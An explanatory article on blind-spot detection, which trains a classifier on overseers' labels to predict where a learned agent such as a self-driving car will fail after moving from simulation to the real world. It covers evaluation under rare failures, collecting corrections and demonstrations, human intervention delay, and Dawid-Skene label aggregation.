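# Predicting where a deployed agent will fail: training a blind-spot classifier on overseers' labels when failures are rare

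## What a blind spot is and why finding one is a classification problem

Blind-spot detection is a machine-learning method for predicting where a trained agent will act unacceptably outside the setting it learned in. The usual example is a self-driving car that learned to drive in a simulator with roads, junctions and ordinary traffic but no ambulances or fire engines. When an ambulance approaches on a real road, the car's software registers a large white vehicle, something it met many times in the simulator, and keeps driving at the speed limit when it should pull over and stop. Nothing in its calculations marks the situation as unusual. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) introduced the problem with this example and proposed training a second model to predict such failures, using the judgements of someone who can see what the car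 misses.

The driving software is an agent, a learned system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule it learned in training for choosing an action from what it observes. The state is how the world really is, including the fact that the vehicle ahead is an ambulance. The observation is the part of the state the agent can perceive, here a large white vehicle at some distance. The overseer (called the "oracle" in the founding papers) is the person or system that judges the agent's actions or shows better ones. It could be a human safety driver or a machine with different sensors, since a lidar measures three-dimensional shape, which a camera doesn't, but misses the colour that a camera records.

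Failures like the one in this example have since occurred on real roads. In July 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. It said cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). In November the robotaxi company Waymo issued two safety recalls over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). NHTSA did not give a technical cause in its letter. Some of these cars may have perceived the ambulance and still chosen badly, which calls for a different repair.

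### The formal definition

Many different states can produce the same observation, a situation that researchers call perceptual aliasing. Write O(s) for the observation that state s produces, π(o) for the action that the policy picks on observation o, and A(s, a) for the overseer's judgement of action a in state s, with 0 for acceptable and 1 for unacceptable. An observation o is a blind spot, written B(o) = 1, if

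there is at least one state s such that O(s) = o and A(s, π(o)) = 1.

The car receives the same observation from a street with a delivery van as from a street with an ambulance. Driving on is acceptable with the van but not with the ambulance, so the observation is a blind spot even when the vehicle is a van. The 2018 paper described blind spots in terms of simulator states. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) described them in terms of observations, and the formula above follows that paper.

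Blind spots depend on the overseer's standards as well as on the agent. The original experiments used simple video games and a simulated overseer, which accepted an action if its long-run value fell within a chosen margin of the best action's value. With a tighter margin, more observations become blind spots even though the agent has not changed.

An overseer can judge only a limited number of actions, and the agent will later meet many observations that nobody has judged. Finding blind spots is therefore a classification problem, in which a model has to learn from labelled examples and generalise to new ones. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' blind-spot model consists of a classifier C, which returns the probability that an observation is a blind spot, and a threshold t, which sets how high that probability must be to raise an alarm. When an alarm is raised, the agent stops and asks the overseer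 what to do. Otherwise it follows its policy.

### Any failure, or how many failures?

Under this definition, a single bad state is enough to make an observation a blind spot. The observation "large white vehicle" is a blind spot whether one in three such vehicles is an ambulance or one in three million. This has some appeal for errors that must never happen. It also means the observation's status doesn't change when the car moves to a city with more ambulances.

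If one unacceptable action is enough to make an observation a blind spot, coarse observations can turn rare failures into widespread blind spots. In an invented set of 100,000 judged actions, the overseer found 500 unacceptable. If the agent can distinguish 1,000 observations, each of which came up 100 times, and the 500 failures fell on 500 different observations, then half of the observations are blind spots, even though the agent acted acceptably 99.5% of the time. With a poorer camera, the agent might distinguish only 100 observations, each covering 1,000 actions. If the failures were spread evenly, five to an observation, every observation would be a blind spot, and a classifier that learned this target perfectly would raise an alarm throughout the drive.

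The list of known blind spots grows as the overseer labels more, even if the agent and the roads stay the same. If the agent fails on some observation one time in 200, the chance of finding at least one failure is about 39% with 100 judgements of that observation and above 99% with 1,000.

The alternative target is the probability of failure:

p(o) = P( A(s, π(o)) = 1, given that O(s) = o ).

p(o) is the share of occasions with observation o on which the agent's action is unacceptable. A blind spot in the original sense is any observation where p(o) is above zero, leaving aside states that never occur. For deciding when to interrupt an agent, p(o) is more useful than that yes-or-no definition because it separates a risk of one in five from a risk of one in a thousand. But p(o) depends on how often each state occurs where the agent is working, so an estimate from one city may be wrong in the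 next. It also treats a needless stop and a blocked ambulance as one failure each, unless someone separately accounts for how serious each one is.

Robotics researchers often judge whole runs instead of single actions. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), the task is to detect as early as possible whether a run will fail, and a warning at any step of a failing run counts as correct. Failure rates per run and per action are not comparable, because a single action among several hundred can make a run fail.

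### Why the agent's confidence and outlier detection miss blind spots

Asking for help whenever it is unsure would be a much simpler safeguard, but it would not keep the agent from making this mistake. The agent computes its confidence from its observation, and the van and the ambulance give it the same observation, so it is equally confident in driving past either one. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore expect blind spots to lie where the agent is confident and wrong, and methods that make an agent cautious when its uncertainty is high give no protection there.

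*PaniCar* (2025), a study of driver-assistance cameras, measured how confidently four object detectors recognised a car with and without its real emergency lights flashing. The flashing made their confidence unstable in the dark, but confidence stayed high when there was enough ambient light. So confidence can react to an ambulance, at least at night. But it measures whether there is a car in the picture, and a detector can be correct about that even when the driving agent should not carry on.

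Outlier detection instead compares each new input with the training data and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. It relies on the agent failing where inputs look unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a common version of this idea on image classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs, which it had never seen. Training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its internal features for the two overlapped heavily. A detector that measured distance in those features had a 53.7% chance of ranking a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one (an AUROC of 0.537), where guessing would give 50%. A detector can miss an ambulance for the same reason if the agent's features represent it only as a large white vehicle.

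The opposite mistake, treating unfamiliar scenes as failures, is also common, because many of them are harmless. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EqC*, tested a robot policy on standard manipulation tasks and on altered versions of them. The robot succeeded in 84.6% of runs with altered lighting and 83.0% with altered backgrounds, and it failed in 5.7% of runs on the original tasks. A rule that predicted failure whenever the lighting or background was altered would have been wrong in more than four out of five of those runs, and it would have missed every failure on the original tasks. *SAFE* (2025), which describes a failure detector for robots, similarly argues that tasks a robot has not seen before probably differ from its training data, but that this alone does not make them failures.

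Outlier detection is still a serious alternative. *SAFE* also cites an evaluation of robot failure detectors in which the two best methods modelled the training data and flagged departures from it. This approach can work well without labelled failures when unfamiliar scenes usually lead to failure and the sensors register the difference. In blind spots of the ambulance type, the sensors do not register the difference. These blind spots are also whole regions of the agent's experience in which the simulator and the world disagree, whereas outliers are usually isolated.

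### Why retraining the policy is not enough

A developer who learns about the ambulances could collect real driving data and retrain the policy. As long as the observation stays the same, retraining only changes which encounters the policy gets wrong. Let q be the share of large white vehicles that are ambulances. Always driving on is wrong in a share q of these encounters, and always pulling over is wrong in the other 1 − q, since the car stops in traffic for every delivery van. Choosing between them at random does no better than the better of the two. The lowest possible error rate is therefore the smaller of q and 1 − q, regardless of how much training the agent gets, unless some other action, such as slowing down, is acceptable in both states.

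This limit also appears in work on agents that see only part of their surroundings. In *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025), a "teacher" with access to the full state trains a "student" without it, and the student generally cannot reproduce the teacher's best policy. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) uses the term "policy-class gap" for the distance between the best policy available to the agent and the best policy with a full view. Giving the agent a memory or a richer class of policies can sometimes help. For example, a car that detected a siren ten seconds ago has information that its current camera image lacks. But the same paper analyses a small system with one visible and one hidden variable, in which learning goes wrong even though the agent could represent a good policy. At the best available policy, the estimated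 curvature of the cost was 16.7, while the true value was 1.11.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) studies agents that serve a user over many rounds, some of which are ambiguous. It proves that an agent that never asks before acting makes errors in proportion to the number of ambiguous rounds, however long it learns. If the agent asks k well-chosen questions with m possible answers each, the bound on those errors shrinks by a factor of m to the power k, so two yes-or-no questions cut it to a quarter. A blind-spot classifier gives the agent a way to tell which rounds are ambiguous, so that it doesn't wear out its overseer by asking on every one.

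Retraining is still useful. If the agent can already perceive the ambulance but has learned the wrong response, more training is the right fix. Once the overseer's labels have shown where the agent's representation falls short, engineers can add what is missing, such as a siren detector, and then retrain. Ramakrishnan and colleagues present blind-spot discovery as the step that must come before that refinement.

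### What the classifier has to be able to see

The classifier can learn to flag a blind spot even though, in the founding papers, it gets the same observation as the agent and so cannot tell an ambulance from a van either. It only has to learn that this agent sometimes goes wrong around large white vehicles, whereas the agent has to choose the right action for the vehicle actually in front of it.

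The method works only if blind spots correlate with features available to the classifier. The agent may have no feature for "emergency vehicle", but it does perceive size and colour, and emergency vehicles tend to be large and often share a colour. In terms of the formula, p(o) has to vary from one observation to another. If emergency vehicles came in every size and colour, p(o) would be the same everywhere, and the best possible classifier would give every observation the same probability.

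Image experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that labels can partly make up for weak features, although they concern unfamiliar images and not an agent's failures. Keeping only the feature dimensions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images improved detection by more than ten percentage points on average. Choosing those dimensions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and an overseer's labels supply the equivalent examples of failures. However, dimensions that helped with one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so a classifier trained on missed ambulances may not also catch missed traffic cones. On the hardest image sets, even a linear classifier trained directly on examples of both kinds could not separate them cleanly. More labels of the same sort would not have helped, because the features did not contain the necessary information in a form the classifier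 could use.

One way around this is to give the classifier inputs the agent lacks, such as readings from another sensor or a longer history. But if those inputs reveal the ambulance directly, it may be simpler to give them to the agent.

### Measuring a classifier when failures are rare

Of the 100,000 judged actions, 500 were unacceptable. The base rate is the true share of failures among the cases considered, here 0.5%. The founding papers call their estimate of it the "prior". A classifier that labels every action safe is right about 99,500 of them, so it is 99.5% accurate, but it is useless because it never flags a failure.

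Suppose a large white vehicle was in view during 2,000 of the actions, and 400 of the 500 failures happened during those actions. A classifier that has learned this pattern raises an alarm on all 2,000 and on no others.

| | Unacceptable action | Acceptable action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| No alarm | 100 | 97,900 | 98,000 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are real failures, here 400 out of 2,000, or 20%. Recall is the share of real failures that raise an alarm, 400 out of 500, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that raise an alarm, 1,600 out of 99,500, or about 1.6%. Overall accuracy is 98.3%, which is lower than that of the classifier that does nothing, so anyone choosing between the two on accuracy would pick the wrong one.

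Without the correlation, the failures would fall evenly across all observations, and the same 2,000 alarms would catch about 10 of them. Precision would drop to 0.5%, the base rate, and recall to 2%.

F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. A perfect score is 1, and the figures in the table give 0.32. Ramakrishnan and colleagues report most of their classification results as F1 scores. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but few people would consider a missed ambulance and an unnecessary question to the overseer equally bad, so a good F1 score is not enough to show that a classifier is fit for use.

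Calibration is a separate property: the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If the classifier gives the 2,000 large-white-vehicle cases a probability of 20%, it is well calibrated on them, because 400 went wrong. If it gives them 90%, it could raise the same alarms, with the same precision and recall, but the probability would mislead anyone who used it to decide whether the risk of an error justifies asking for help. Good calibration is not enough on its own, because a classifier that assigns 0.5% to every one of these 100,000 actions is perfectly calibrated over them but cannot distinguish the dangerous actions from the safe ones.

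A standard classifier learns best when it has many examples of each class, the labels are correct, and the examples are drawn independently of one another. Blind-spot data fall short on all three counts. Failures are rare, so a model can reach a low training error by predicting "safe" everywhere. Some of the labels are also wrong. An overseer who watches the car pass a hundred vans will record a hundred acceptable actions for an observation that is a blind spot, and some ways of collecting labels record harmless differences between agent and overseer as failures. The examples aren't independent because they come from trajectories, which are sequences of actions in which each moment leads to the next. The 500 unacceptable actions might come from only 25 encounters with ambulances, at 20 camera frames each, which would give the classifier closer to 25 independent examples of failure than 500.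 The situations that appear in the data also depend on who was driving.

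## Collecting labels from an overseer

The way a developer collects an overseer's judgements affects how accurate each label is and which situations are missing from the data. Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared five methods, which differ in whether the states are picked by the agent, by the overseer or at random, and in whether the overseer judges the agent's action or only shows a better one.

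### Corrections

To collect corrections, the developer lets the agent act while the overseer watches. If the overseer sees an unacceptable action, they stop the agent and specify a different action. The agent then continues until the next interruption or the end of the task. The developer records a 1 for the observation at each interruption and a 0 for every other observation, since any action the overseer doesn't interrupt counts as approved.

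For a self-driving car, the overseer is a safety driver who takes control when the car fails to pull over for an ambulance. The driver directly judges the agent's own decision, in a situation that the agent got itself into, but has to watch constantly to do so. With 25 ambulance encounters in 100,000 actions, as in the invented data set above, the driver would watch about 4,000 actions for each encounter.

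Corrections also leave out the most dangerous states. The safety driver takes over early, so the data show the ambulance approaching but not the car still blocking it ten seconds later. If the agent later starts in such a state, the classifier has no labels near it. Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2020) tested how much this matters by letting an agent in a game run without interruption while they recorded the verdicts. The resulting classifier was much more useful for deciding when to ask for help, but collecting data this way on a road would be unsafe.

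### Demonstrations, with and without review

In a demonstration, the overseer performs the task while the agent's software computes the action the agent would have taken at each state s. The developer compares this with the overseer's action, π*(s), and labels the state 0 if the two actions match and 1 if they differ.

Demonstrations are often easier to collect than corrections because the overseer just does the task, and nobody has to put an unreliable agent in control. Recordings of ordinary human driving could serve as demonstrations, as long as they include the sensor data that the agent needs.

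The labels are less accurate, though. If the human driver overtakes a parked van on the left and the agent would have waited behind it, the developer records a failure even though both actions were fine. Action mismatch noise is the label error caused by recording such harmless differences between agent and overseer as failures. The original experiments used games with two or three possible actions, so it was clear when two actions differed. But a steering angle can take any value, and two drivers will almost never choose the same one, so the developer has to decide how large a difference counts as a mismatch, which amounts to guessing what the overseer would accept.

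The overseer can remove this noise by reviewing the mismatches after the demonstration and judging whether each of the agent's intended actions would have been acceptable. Harmless differences are relabeled 0, and real failures stay at 1. The review takes a second session, and the overseer has to judge actions whose consequences nobody saw.

Demonstrations, reviewed or not, cover only the states that a competent overseer gets into. For example, a good driver pulls over early for an ambulance, so the recordings never show the car in its way.

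### Randomly chosen states

The remaining two methods pick states at random from all those that could occur. The overseer either judges the agent's action in each state or shows what they would do, in which case the developer again records mismatches as failures. Every state has a chance of appearing, including the most dangerous ones, and the examples are independent because they don't come from a single drive.

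Ramakrishnan and colleagues included random states as a baseline but called them unrealistic, because a person would not naturally give feedback that way. They could sample at random only because their "real world" was itself a game. To label a random dangerous state on a road, someone would have to put a real car into it. A simulator can jump to any state, but the one used to train the agent contains no ambulances. The developer would need a second simulator that does, and anyone who could build it would already know what the first one lacked.

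Picking random frames from recorded drives is much easier and breaks up the sequences, but the frames still come only from places the driver chose to go.

### The two test games

In Catcher, fruit falls from the top of the screen and the agent moves a paddle along the bottom. It can go left, go right or stay still. It observes its own horizontal position and the fruit's position. During training all fruit is good, and the agent gets a higher reward the closer the paddle is to being under the fruit.

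The "real" version of Catcher adds bad fruit, which the agent can't tell apart from good fruit. The left half of the screen works as in training. On the right half, each fruit has a fixed chance of being bad. The reward for bad fruit increases with the agent's distance from it, and the agent loses 100 points for being directly underneath. The agent heads for every fruit, so it is wrong whenever the fruit is bad.

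In Flappy Bird, the agent steers a bird through gaps between pipes by flapping upwards or letting gravity pull it down. It observes the heights of the pipes, the bird's height and speed, and the distance to the next pipe. It earns 10 points for passing a pipe, loses 10 for crashing, and earns a small bonus for flying high. The real version has steel pipes and copper pipes, which the agent cannot tell apart. Steel pipes work as before. Low copper pipes can cause heavy winds, so the bird should approach them low, and the agent loses 100 points for flying high there.

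No person labelled any of this. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained a second agent that could see the type of fruit or pipe and used its action values as the overseer. An action value Q(s, a) is the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. The cost of a mistake is the gap between the best action a* and the one the agent chose:

Δ(s, a) = Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a).

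The simulated overseer accepts an action if this gap is smaller than a cut-off δ. The researchers set δ at a chosen percentile of the gaps across all states and actions. Their lenient overseer used the 95th percentile in Catcher, so it objected only to about the worst 5% of possible mistakes. In Flappy Bird, it used the 70th percentile. Their strict overseer accepted only the best action.

A lenient cut-off leaves fewer blind spots to find. It also makes mismatches between agent and overseer less informative, because they are usually harmless when most actions are acceptable.

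### How the label types compared

The table gives F1 scores in Catcher for observations that did not appear in the training data.

| Kind of label | Strict overseer | Lenient overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Random states, action judged | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Random states, mismatches | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Corrections | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Demonstrations, mismatches not reviewed | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Demonstrations, mismatches reviewed | 0.45 | 0.15 |

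Comparisons within a column are safer than comparisons across them, because the strict and lenient overseers define different sets of blind spots.

Under the strict overseer, scores depended mostly on how the states were chosen. Random states gave almost perfect scores with either kind of judgement, so the game's features were good enough to find the blind spots. Corrections and demonstrations scored about half as high and were close to each other. A strict overseer redirects the agent at its first departure from the best action, so a supervised agent follows nearly the same path as a demonstrator.

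Corrections did clearly better than demonstrations under the lenient overseer, who let the agent approach a bad fruit and stepped in only when the danger was serious. The correction data therefore included states close to the danger, but the demonstrator moved away from bad fruit at once.

Reviewing the demonstrations lowered the score from 0.27 to 0.15, even though it made the individual labels more accurate. When a bad fruit fell during a demonstration, the overseer's paddle was far away and moving further off. The agent would have moved towards the fruit, so the unreviewed label was 1. On review, the lenient overseer judged that one step towards a distant bad fruit did little harm, so the label became 0. Review removed most of the unacceptable labels in this way.

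The demonstrations included observations with the paddle close to a fruit only when the fruit was good. The agent and the overseer agreed there, so the label was 0. Since good and bad fruit look the same to the agent, those observations were the actual blind spots. After the review, nearly every observation in the data set therefore had a safe label, including those where the agent would fail. With so few failures left, the method also underestimated how common blind spots were. Even on observations that appeared in the training data, F1 fell from 0.21 to 0.08.

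The unreviewed labels were often wrong, but the errors were in states that led towards danger. A classifier trained on these labels made the agent ask for help while it was still far from the bad fruit, and the overseer then steered it to safety. In Flappy Bird, an agent that relied on reviewed demonstrations from a lenient overseer did worse than one that never asked for help.

The review did harm because it covered states that the overseer had visited, and the reviewed labels were then used to predict failures in states that the agent would visit. This doesn't mean that inaccurate labels are better in general. With the strict overseer, the review had little to change, because any departure from the best action really was unacceptable.

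The demonstrations in the table also came from an overseer who always took the best action, which few people do. In a separate Catcher experiment with 50,000 labels, Ramakrishnan and colleagues used a demonstrator who picked at random among the acceptable actions, and F1 on unseen observations rose from 0.26 to 0.40. The varied behaviour produced more mismatches but spread them more evenly over the safe observations, which made the true labels easier to estimate. Some variation among human demonstrators may therefore help.

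### When people step in

The simulated overseer compares each action with the best one available at that moment. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do the same. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, in 24 training runs with about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers also trained a reference model for each task to estimate the value of any action.

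People tended to take over after the robot had stalled or lost ground for a while. Just before they intervened, its actions were almost as good, relative to the best available action, as at other times. On held-out test data, a rule based on recent progress predicted interventions with 18% precision and 61% recall. A rule based on the value of the current action had 11% precision, compared with 8% for random guessing.

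That is evidence against the founding papers' model of an overseer, but it does not show that the progress rule is a good replacement, because more than four out of five of the interventions it predicted were wrong. The protocol also had participants intervene when the robot was failing or making too little progress, which may partly explain why progress predicted their interventions.

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed a larger data set of 7,435 episodes and 3,585 corrections, in which 120 people supervised a physical robot arm as it placed shapes into holes. A model that used seven features of the robot's motion predicted interventions better than one that used only how efficient the motion was. The results also suggested that people respond to what the robot has been doing for some time. But the robot's distance from its goal, a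 simple measure of progress, made most of the predictions worse. This need not contradict Teegavarapu and colleagues, who measured change over time, but it shows that "progress" does not yet describe precisely what people react to.

Training a blind-spot classifier on corrections is difficult because it can be unclear which action a correction refers to. In the *Q-OIL* data, the human's action had a higher value than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, as estimated by the reference model. In the rest, both actions may have been poor, and the estimates are imperfect. But the mistake that provoked the correction may also have happened several steps earlier, and a label attached to the moment of takeover would miss it.

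### Delay and fatigue

People also react late. In the study by Wang and colleagues, participants often waited until the robot had nearly finished before correcting it, even though they believed their bonus depended on its success. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, observed several kinds of delay in people supervising a car in a simple driving simulator. Sometimes the overseer did not react in time, and sometimes they saw the mistake but waited to see whether the car would recover. In some cases they took over too late to prevent a crash.

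The rule that silence means approval mislabels failures when the overseer reacts late. Each of the 25 ambulance encounters in the invented data set lasted 20 camera frames. Suppose the safety driver needs 10 frames to react. The developer records a 0 for the first 10 frames and a 1 for the eleventh, and the takeover prevents failures in the remaining nine. The data set then contains 25 correct failure labels and 250 failures labelled as acceptable.

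Zhu and colleagues measured how delays in an overseer's interventions affect policy training. Because their simulated humanoid was too hard for people to control, they used an artificial expert and varied how late it intervened. With data sets of equal size, the average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long ones. On a simulated highway with human overseers, they also tested an earlier method that treats steps well away from any intervention as good. Policies trained with this method crashed or otherwise failed in every run, compared with 85% of runs for a policy that imitated the overseers' actions. On a roundabout and at a junction, however, the method failed no more often than imitation, so the harm from assuming these steps are good varies with the task.

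To correct for late interventions, the researchers asked overseers afterwards to rate how late each one had been, on a four-point scale. A 1 meant a minor mistake, a 2 a serious one that would lead to a crash within ten steps, a 3 a situation that needed immediate action, and a 4 that the intervention came too late. The highway failure rate fell to 34% with these ratings, compared with 58% when the researchers replaced them with a rough guess, so the ratings themselves were useful. These results concern policies rather than blind-spot classifiers, but the labels have the same fault in both cases.

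A simpler remedy is to label the states before a correction instead of those during it. Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, trained a classifier to detect when a real robot's actions needed adjusting. One version learned from the states during human corrections and never raised an alarm in ten runs without human help. During a correction, the person had already changed what the robot was doing, so the training examples did not resemble the situations in which the robot needed help. Another version learned from the five states before each correction and raised an alarm in all ten runs.

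Raising an alarm in every run does not prove that the alarms were right. On a task that involved inserting a marker into a groove, the second version detected only 17 of 36 corrections that it had not seen in training, although it was better than chance at picking out the states just before a correction, which were 3.7% of the total. The best number of steps to label before a correction probably also depends on the task. Zhu and colleagues got poor results when they labelled all 30 steps before an intervention as bad, because many of those steps were fine.

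Another way to reduce delay is to show the overseer what the agent is about to do. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the operator sees the robot's predicted motion and takes over before an expected error. The robot's policy keeps predicting while the human is in control, so the developer gets a record of what the robot would have done at those points. But once the operator takes over, nobody finds out whether the predicted motion would have failed.

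None of these studies measured fatigue directly, but Zhu and colleagues list distraction and growing trust in an improving policy as causes of delay. A tired or trusting overseer intervenes less, and the method records the missed failures as acceptable actions, so the agent would appear to get safer during a long shift. A developer can check for this by recording how long each overseer has been on duty and occasionally showing them a known failure.

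### Disagreement about what is acceptable

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka et al., 2026) reports a study in which 27 people watched identical recordings of a robot exploring four simulated tunnels. Each person could intervene once per recording, by giving the robot a new point to drive to. The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced users, who gave the robot more time to solve its own problems. If a developer used these interventions as labels, one overseer would mark the same few seconds of behaviour as a failure and another would mark them as acceptable.

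The researchers then simulated the outcome of each intervention. The robot explored significantly more of the tunnel with help from intermediate or experienced users than it did alone. Help from novices made no significant difference overall, and some of their interventions made things worse. In one of the four tunnels, the robot did better alone than with help from any group. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as experienced users at 6.8, while intermediate users gave 4.2. Only 19 people answered that question and the experienced group was very small, but the result is a reason not to give more weight to labels from confident overseers.

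Some of this disagreement comes from different standards rather than mistakes. One participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck, because it sometimes freed itself. Someone who steps in after five seconds is applying a stricter rule to the same events. The strict and lenient overseers in Catcher differ in a similar way, but people rarely state their cut-off and may change it as they go along. Their cut-off can also depend on how capable the robot seems. In earlier work on the same robot-arm data, Wang and colleagues found that people intervened earlier, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more capable.

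### Which labels to collect

Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the best kind of label depends on the task. Corrections suit tasks where the agent already works under supervision and a few seconds of bad behaviour do little harm, such as a robot arm sorting soft objects. The overseer should let small errors run so that the data include states closer to failure. The developer should then label some of the steps before each takeover as failures and leave out ambiguous steps rather than label them acceptable.

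Demonstrations suit tasks where even a brief error could kill someone, and tasks where recordings of skilled people already exist. Leaving the mismatches unreviewed can be better if the aim is to keep the agent away from danger and extra alarms are tolerable. Reviewing them makes sense when the overseer encounters the same situations the agent would, or when the developer can add corrections to cover situations the demonstrations miss.

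Random states are worth using wherever a developer can create them, for example in a detailed simulator built after the first failures are discovered. Overseers can also judge random frames from recordings, preferably of the agent itself.

When the overseers are human, it is worth having several of them label the same few recordings before the main collection starts. Their disagreements show where the standard is unclear, and the developer can then clarify it in writing, with examples. A graded scale, like the one Zhu and colleagues used for delay, keeps more information than a yes-or-no label and lets the developer change the cut-off later without collecting new labels.

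## Working out the true label from partly wrong ones

Once the overseer has finished labeling, the developer has a list of labels for each observation, and many of the lists contain contradictions. The observation "large white vehicle" might have 95 labels of "acceptable" and five of "unacceptable". Before training a classifier, the developer has to decide what each list implies about the true label, which depends on the kind of error that produced the contradiction.

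### How much a clean record proves

State representation noise is label error that occurs when states the agent cannot tell apart, such as the van and the ambulance, receive different labels. If the overseer judges the agent's own actions and never makes mistakes, a single "unacceptable" label is enough to prove that the observation is a blind spot. But Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that no number of "acceptable" labels can prove the observation is safe, since the next large white vehicle may be an ambulance.

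A clean record does lower the probability, though. Suppose 10% of observations are blind spots, and the agent acts unacceptably on 5% of its visits to a blind spot. A blind spot then gets through n visits without a failure with probability 0.95^n, while a safe observation always does. By Bayes' rule, an observation with n clean visits is a blind spot with probability

0.1 × 0.95^n / (0.1 × 0.95^n + 0.9).

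The probability that the situation is a blind spot falls to 3.8% after 20 clean visits and 0.5% after 60. If the agent fails on only one in 200 visits to a blind spot, the probability is still 7.6% after 60 clean visits. The developer therefore has to keep the number of labels as well as the majority label, because 60 clean visits justify much more confidence than three.

### How rarity multiplies false labels

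Action mismatch noise instead makes the "unacceptable" labels unreliable, because safe observations get failure labels too. An overseer who judges the agent directly can add to these false labels by objecting to harmless actions.

When real failures are rare, even a low rate of false labels can make most of the failure labels wrong. In the invented set of 100,000 judged actions, 500 are unacceptable. An overseer who catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the safe actions produces 450 true failure labels and 995 false ones. Only 31% of the failure labels are right, although the overseer judged almost 99% of all actions correctly. The base rate estimated from the raw labels is also too high, at 1.4% instead of the true 0.5%.

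A perfect recheck of the 1,445 flagged actions would correct the 995 that were wrongly flagged, but it would not find the 50 failures that the overseer missed. Those are among the 98,555 actions labelled acceptable, and someone checking these at random would find about one failure in every 2,000 actions.

### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published an algorithm for combining the answers of several unreliable observers when nobody knows the right answer. If the developer knew which observations were blind spots, they could count how often blind spots and other observations each received an "unacceptable" label. They could also work in the other direction, using those rates to calculate which observations were probably blind spots. The developer knows neither at the start, so the algorithm begins with a rough guess and alternates between the two calculations.

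The original version estimates separate error rates for each observer. Ramakrishnan and colleagues pool all the labels, so their version has three unknowns:

- α, the share of observations that are blind spots
- ψ_B, the share of labels on blind spots that are "unacceptable"
- ψ_S, the share of labels on safe observations that are "unacceptable"

Observation i has n_i labels, of which u_i are "unacceptable". The current estimate of the probability that observation i is a blind spot is w_i. The algorithm starts by setting w_i to the share of "unacceptable" labels, u_i / n_i. It then repeats two steps.

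The M step (for "maximisation") estimates the three unknowns from the current probabilities, where N is the number of observations and each sum runs over all of them:

α = Σ w_i / N

ψ_B = Σ w_i u_i / Σ w_i n_i

ψ_S = Σ (1 − w_i) u_i / Σ (1 − w_i) n_i

The E step (for "expectation") applies Bayes' rule to each observation with those estimates:

w_i = α ψ_B^u_i (1 − ψ_B)^(n_i − u_i) / [α ψ_B^u_i (1 − ψ_B)^(n_i − u_i) + (1 − α) ψ_S^u_i (1 − ψ_S)^(n_i − u_i)].

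Suppose the M step has just given α = 0.1, ψ_B = 0.6 and ψ_S = 0.15. For an observation with two "unacceptable" labels out of five, the blind-spot term is 0.1 × 0.6² × 0.4³ = 0.0023 and the safe term is 0.9 × 0.15² × 0.85³ = 0.0124. The probability of a blind spot is 0.0023 divided by the sum of the two terms, or 16%. With three "unacceptable" labels out of five, it rises to 61%.

| "Unacceptable" labels out of five | Probability of a blind spot |
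|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 2.1% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 61% |
| 4 | 93% |
| 5 | 99% |

The next M step uses these probabilities as fractional memberships. For a data set of only three observations, with three, two and no "unacceptable" labels, the new α would be (0.61 + 0.16 + 0.003) / 3, or about 0.26, the new ψ_B would be 0.56, and the new ψ_S would be 0.26. The algorithm continues until the estimates stop changing. It gives the developer an estimated label for each observation, a confidence in that label, and an estimate of how common blind spots are.

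### A stricter version for corrections

Corrections, reviewed demonstrations and random states in which the overseer judges the agent's action contain no action mismatch noise. With these methods, a reliable overseer never labels a safe observation "unacceptable". Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore fix ψ_S at zero, which leaves only α and ψ_B to estimate. A single "unacceptable" label then makes the probability of a blind spot 1. For an observation with no "unacceptable" labels, the algorithm uses the formula at the start of this section but estimates the 10% and the 5% from the data.

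In this version, the algorithm declares a safe observation a blind spot after a single false alarm from the overseer. If the overseer wrongly objects to 1% of safe actions and the agent visits each observation 100 times, the algorithm will declare 63% of the safe observations blind spots. With human overseers, it would be safer to fix ψ_S at a small positive value, which the developer can measure by rechecking a sample of objections.

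### Comparison with majority vote and with no aggregation

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the unconstrained algorithm in Catcher, a fruit-catching game, and averaged the results over 25 runs. They compared it with a majority vote, which gives each observation its most frequent label, and with no aggregation, which passes every label straight to the classifier. They scored each method by F1 on observations that had appeared in the data, giving more weight to those the agent visits often.

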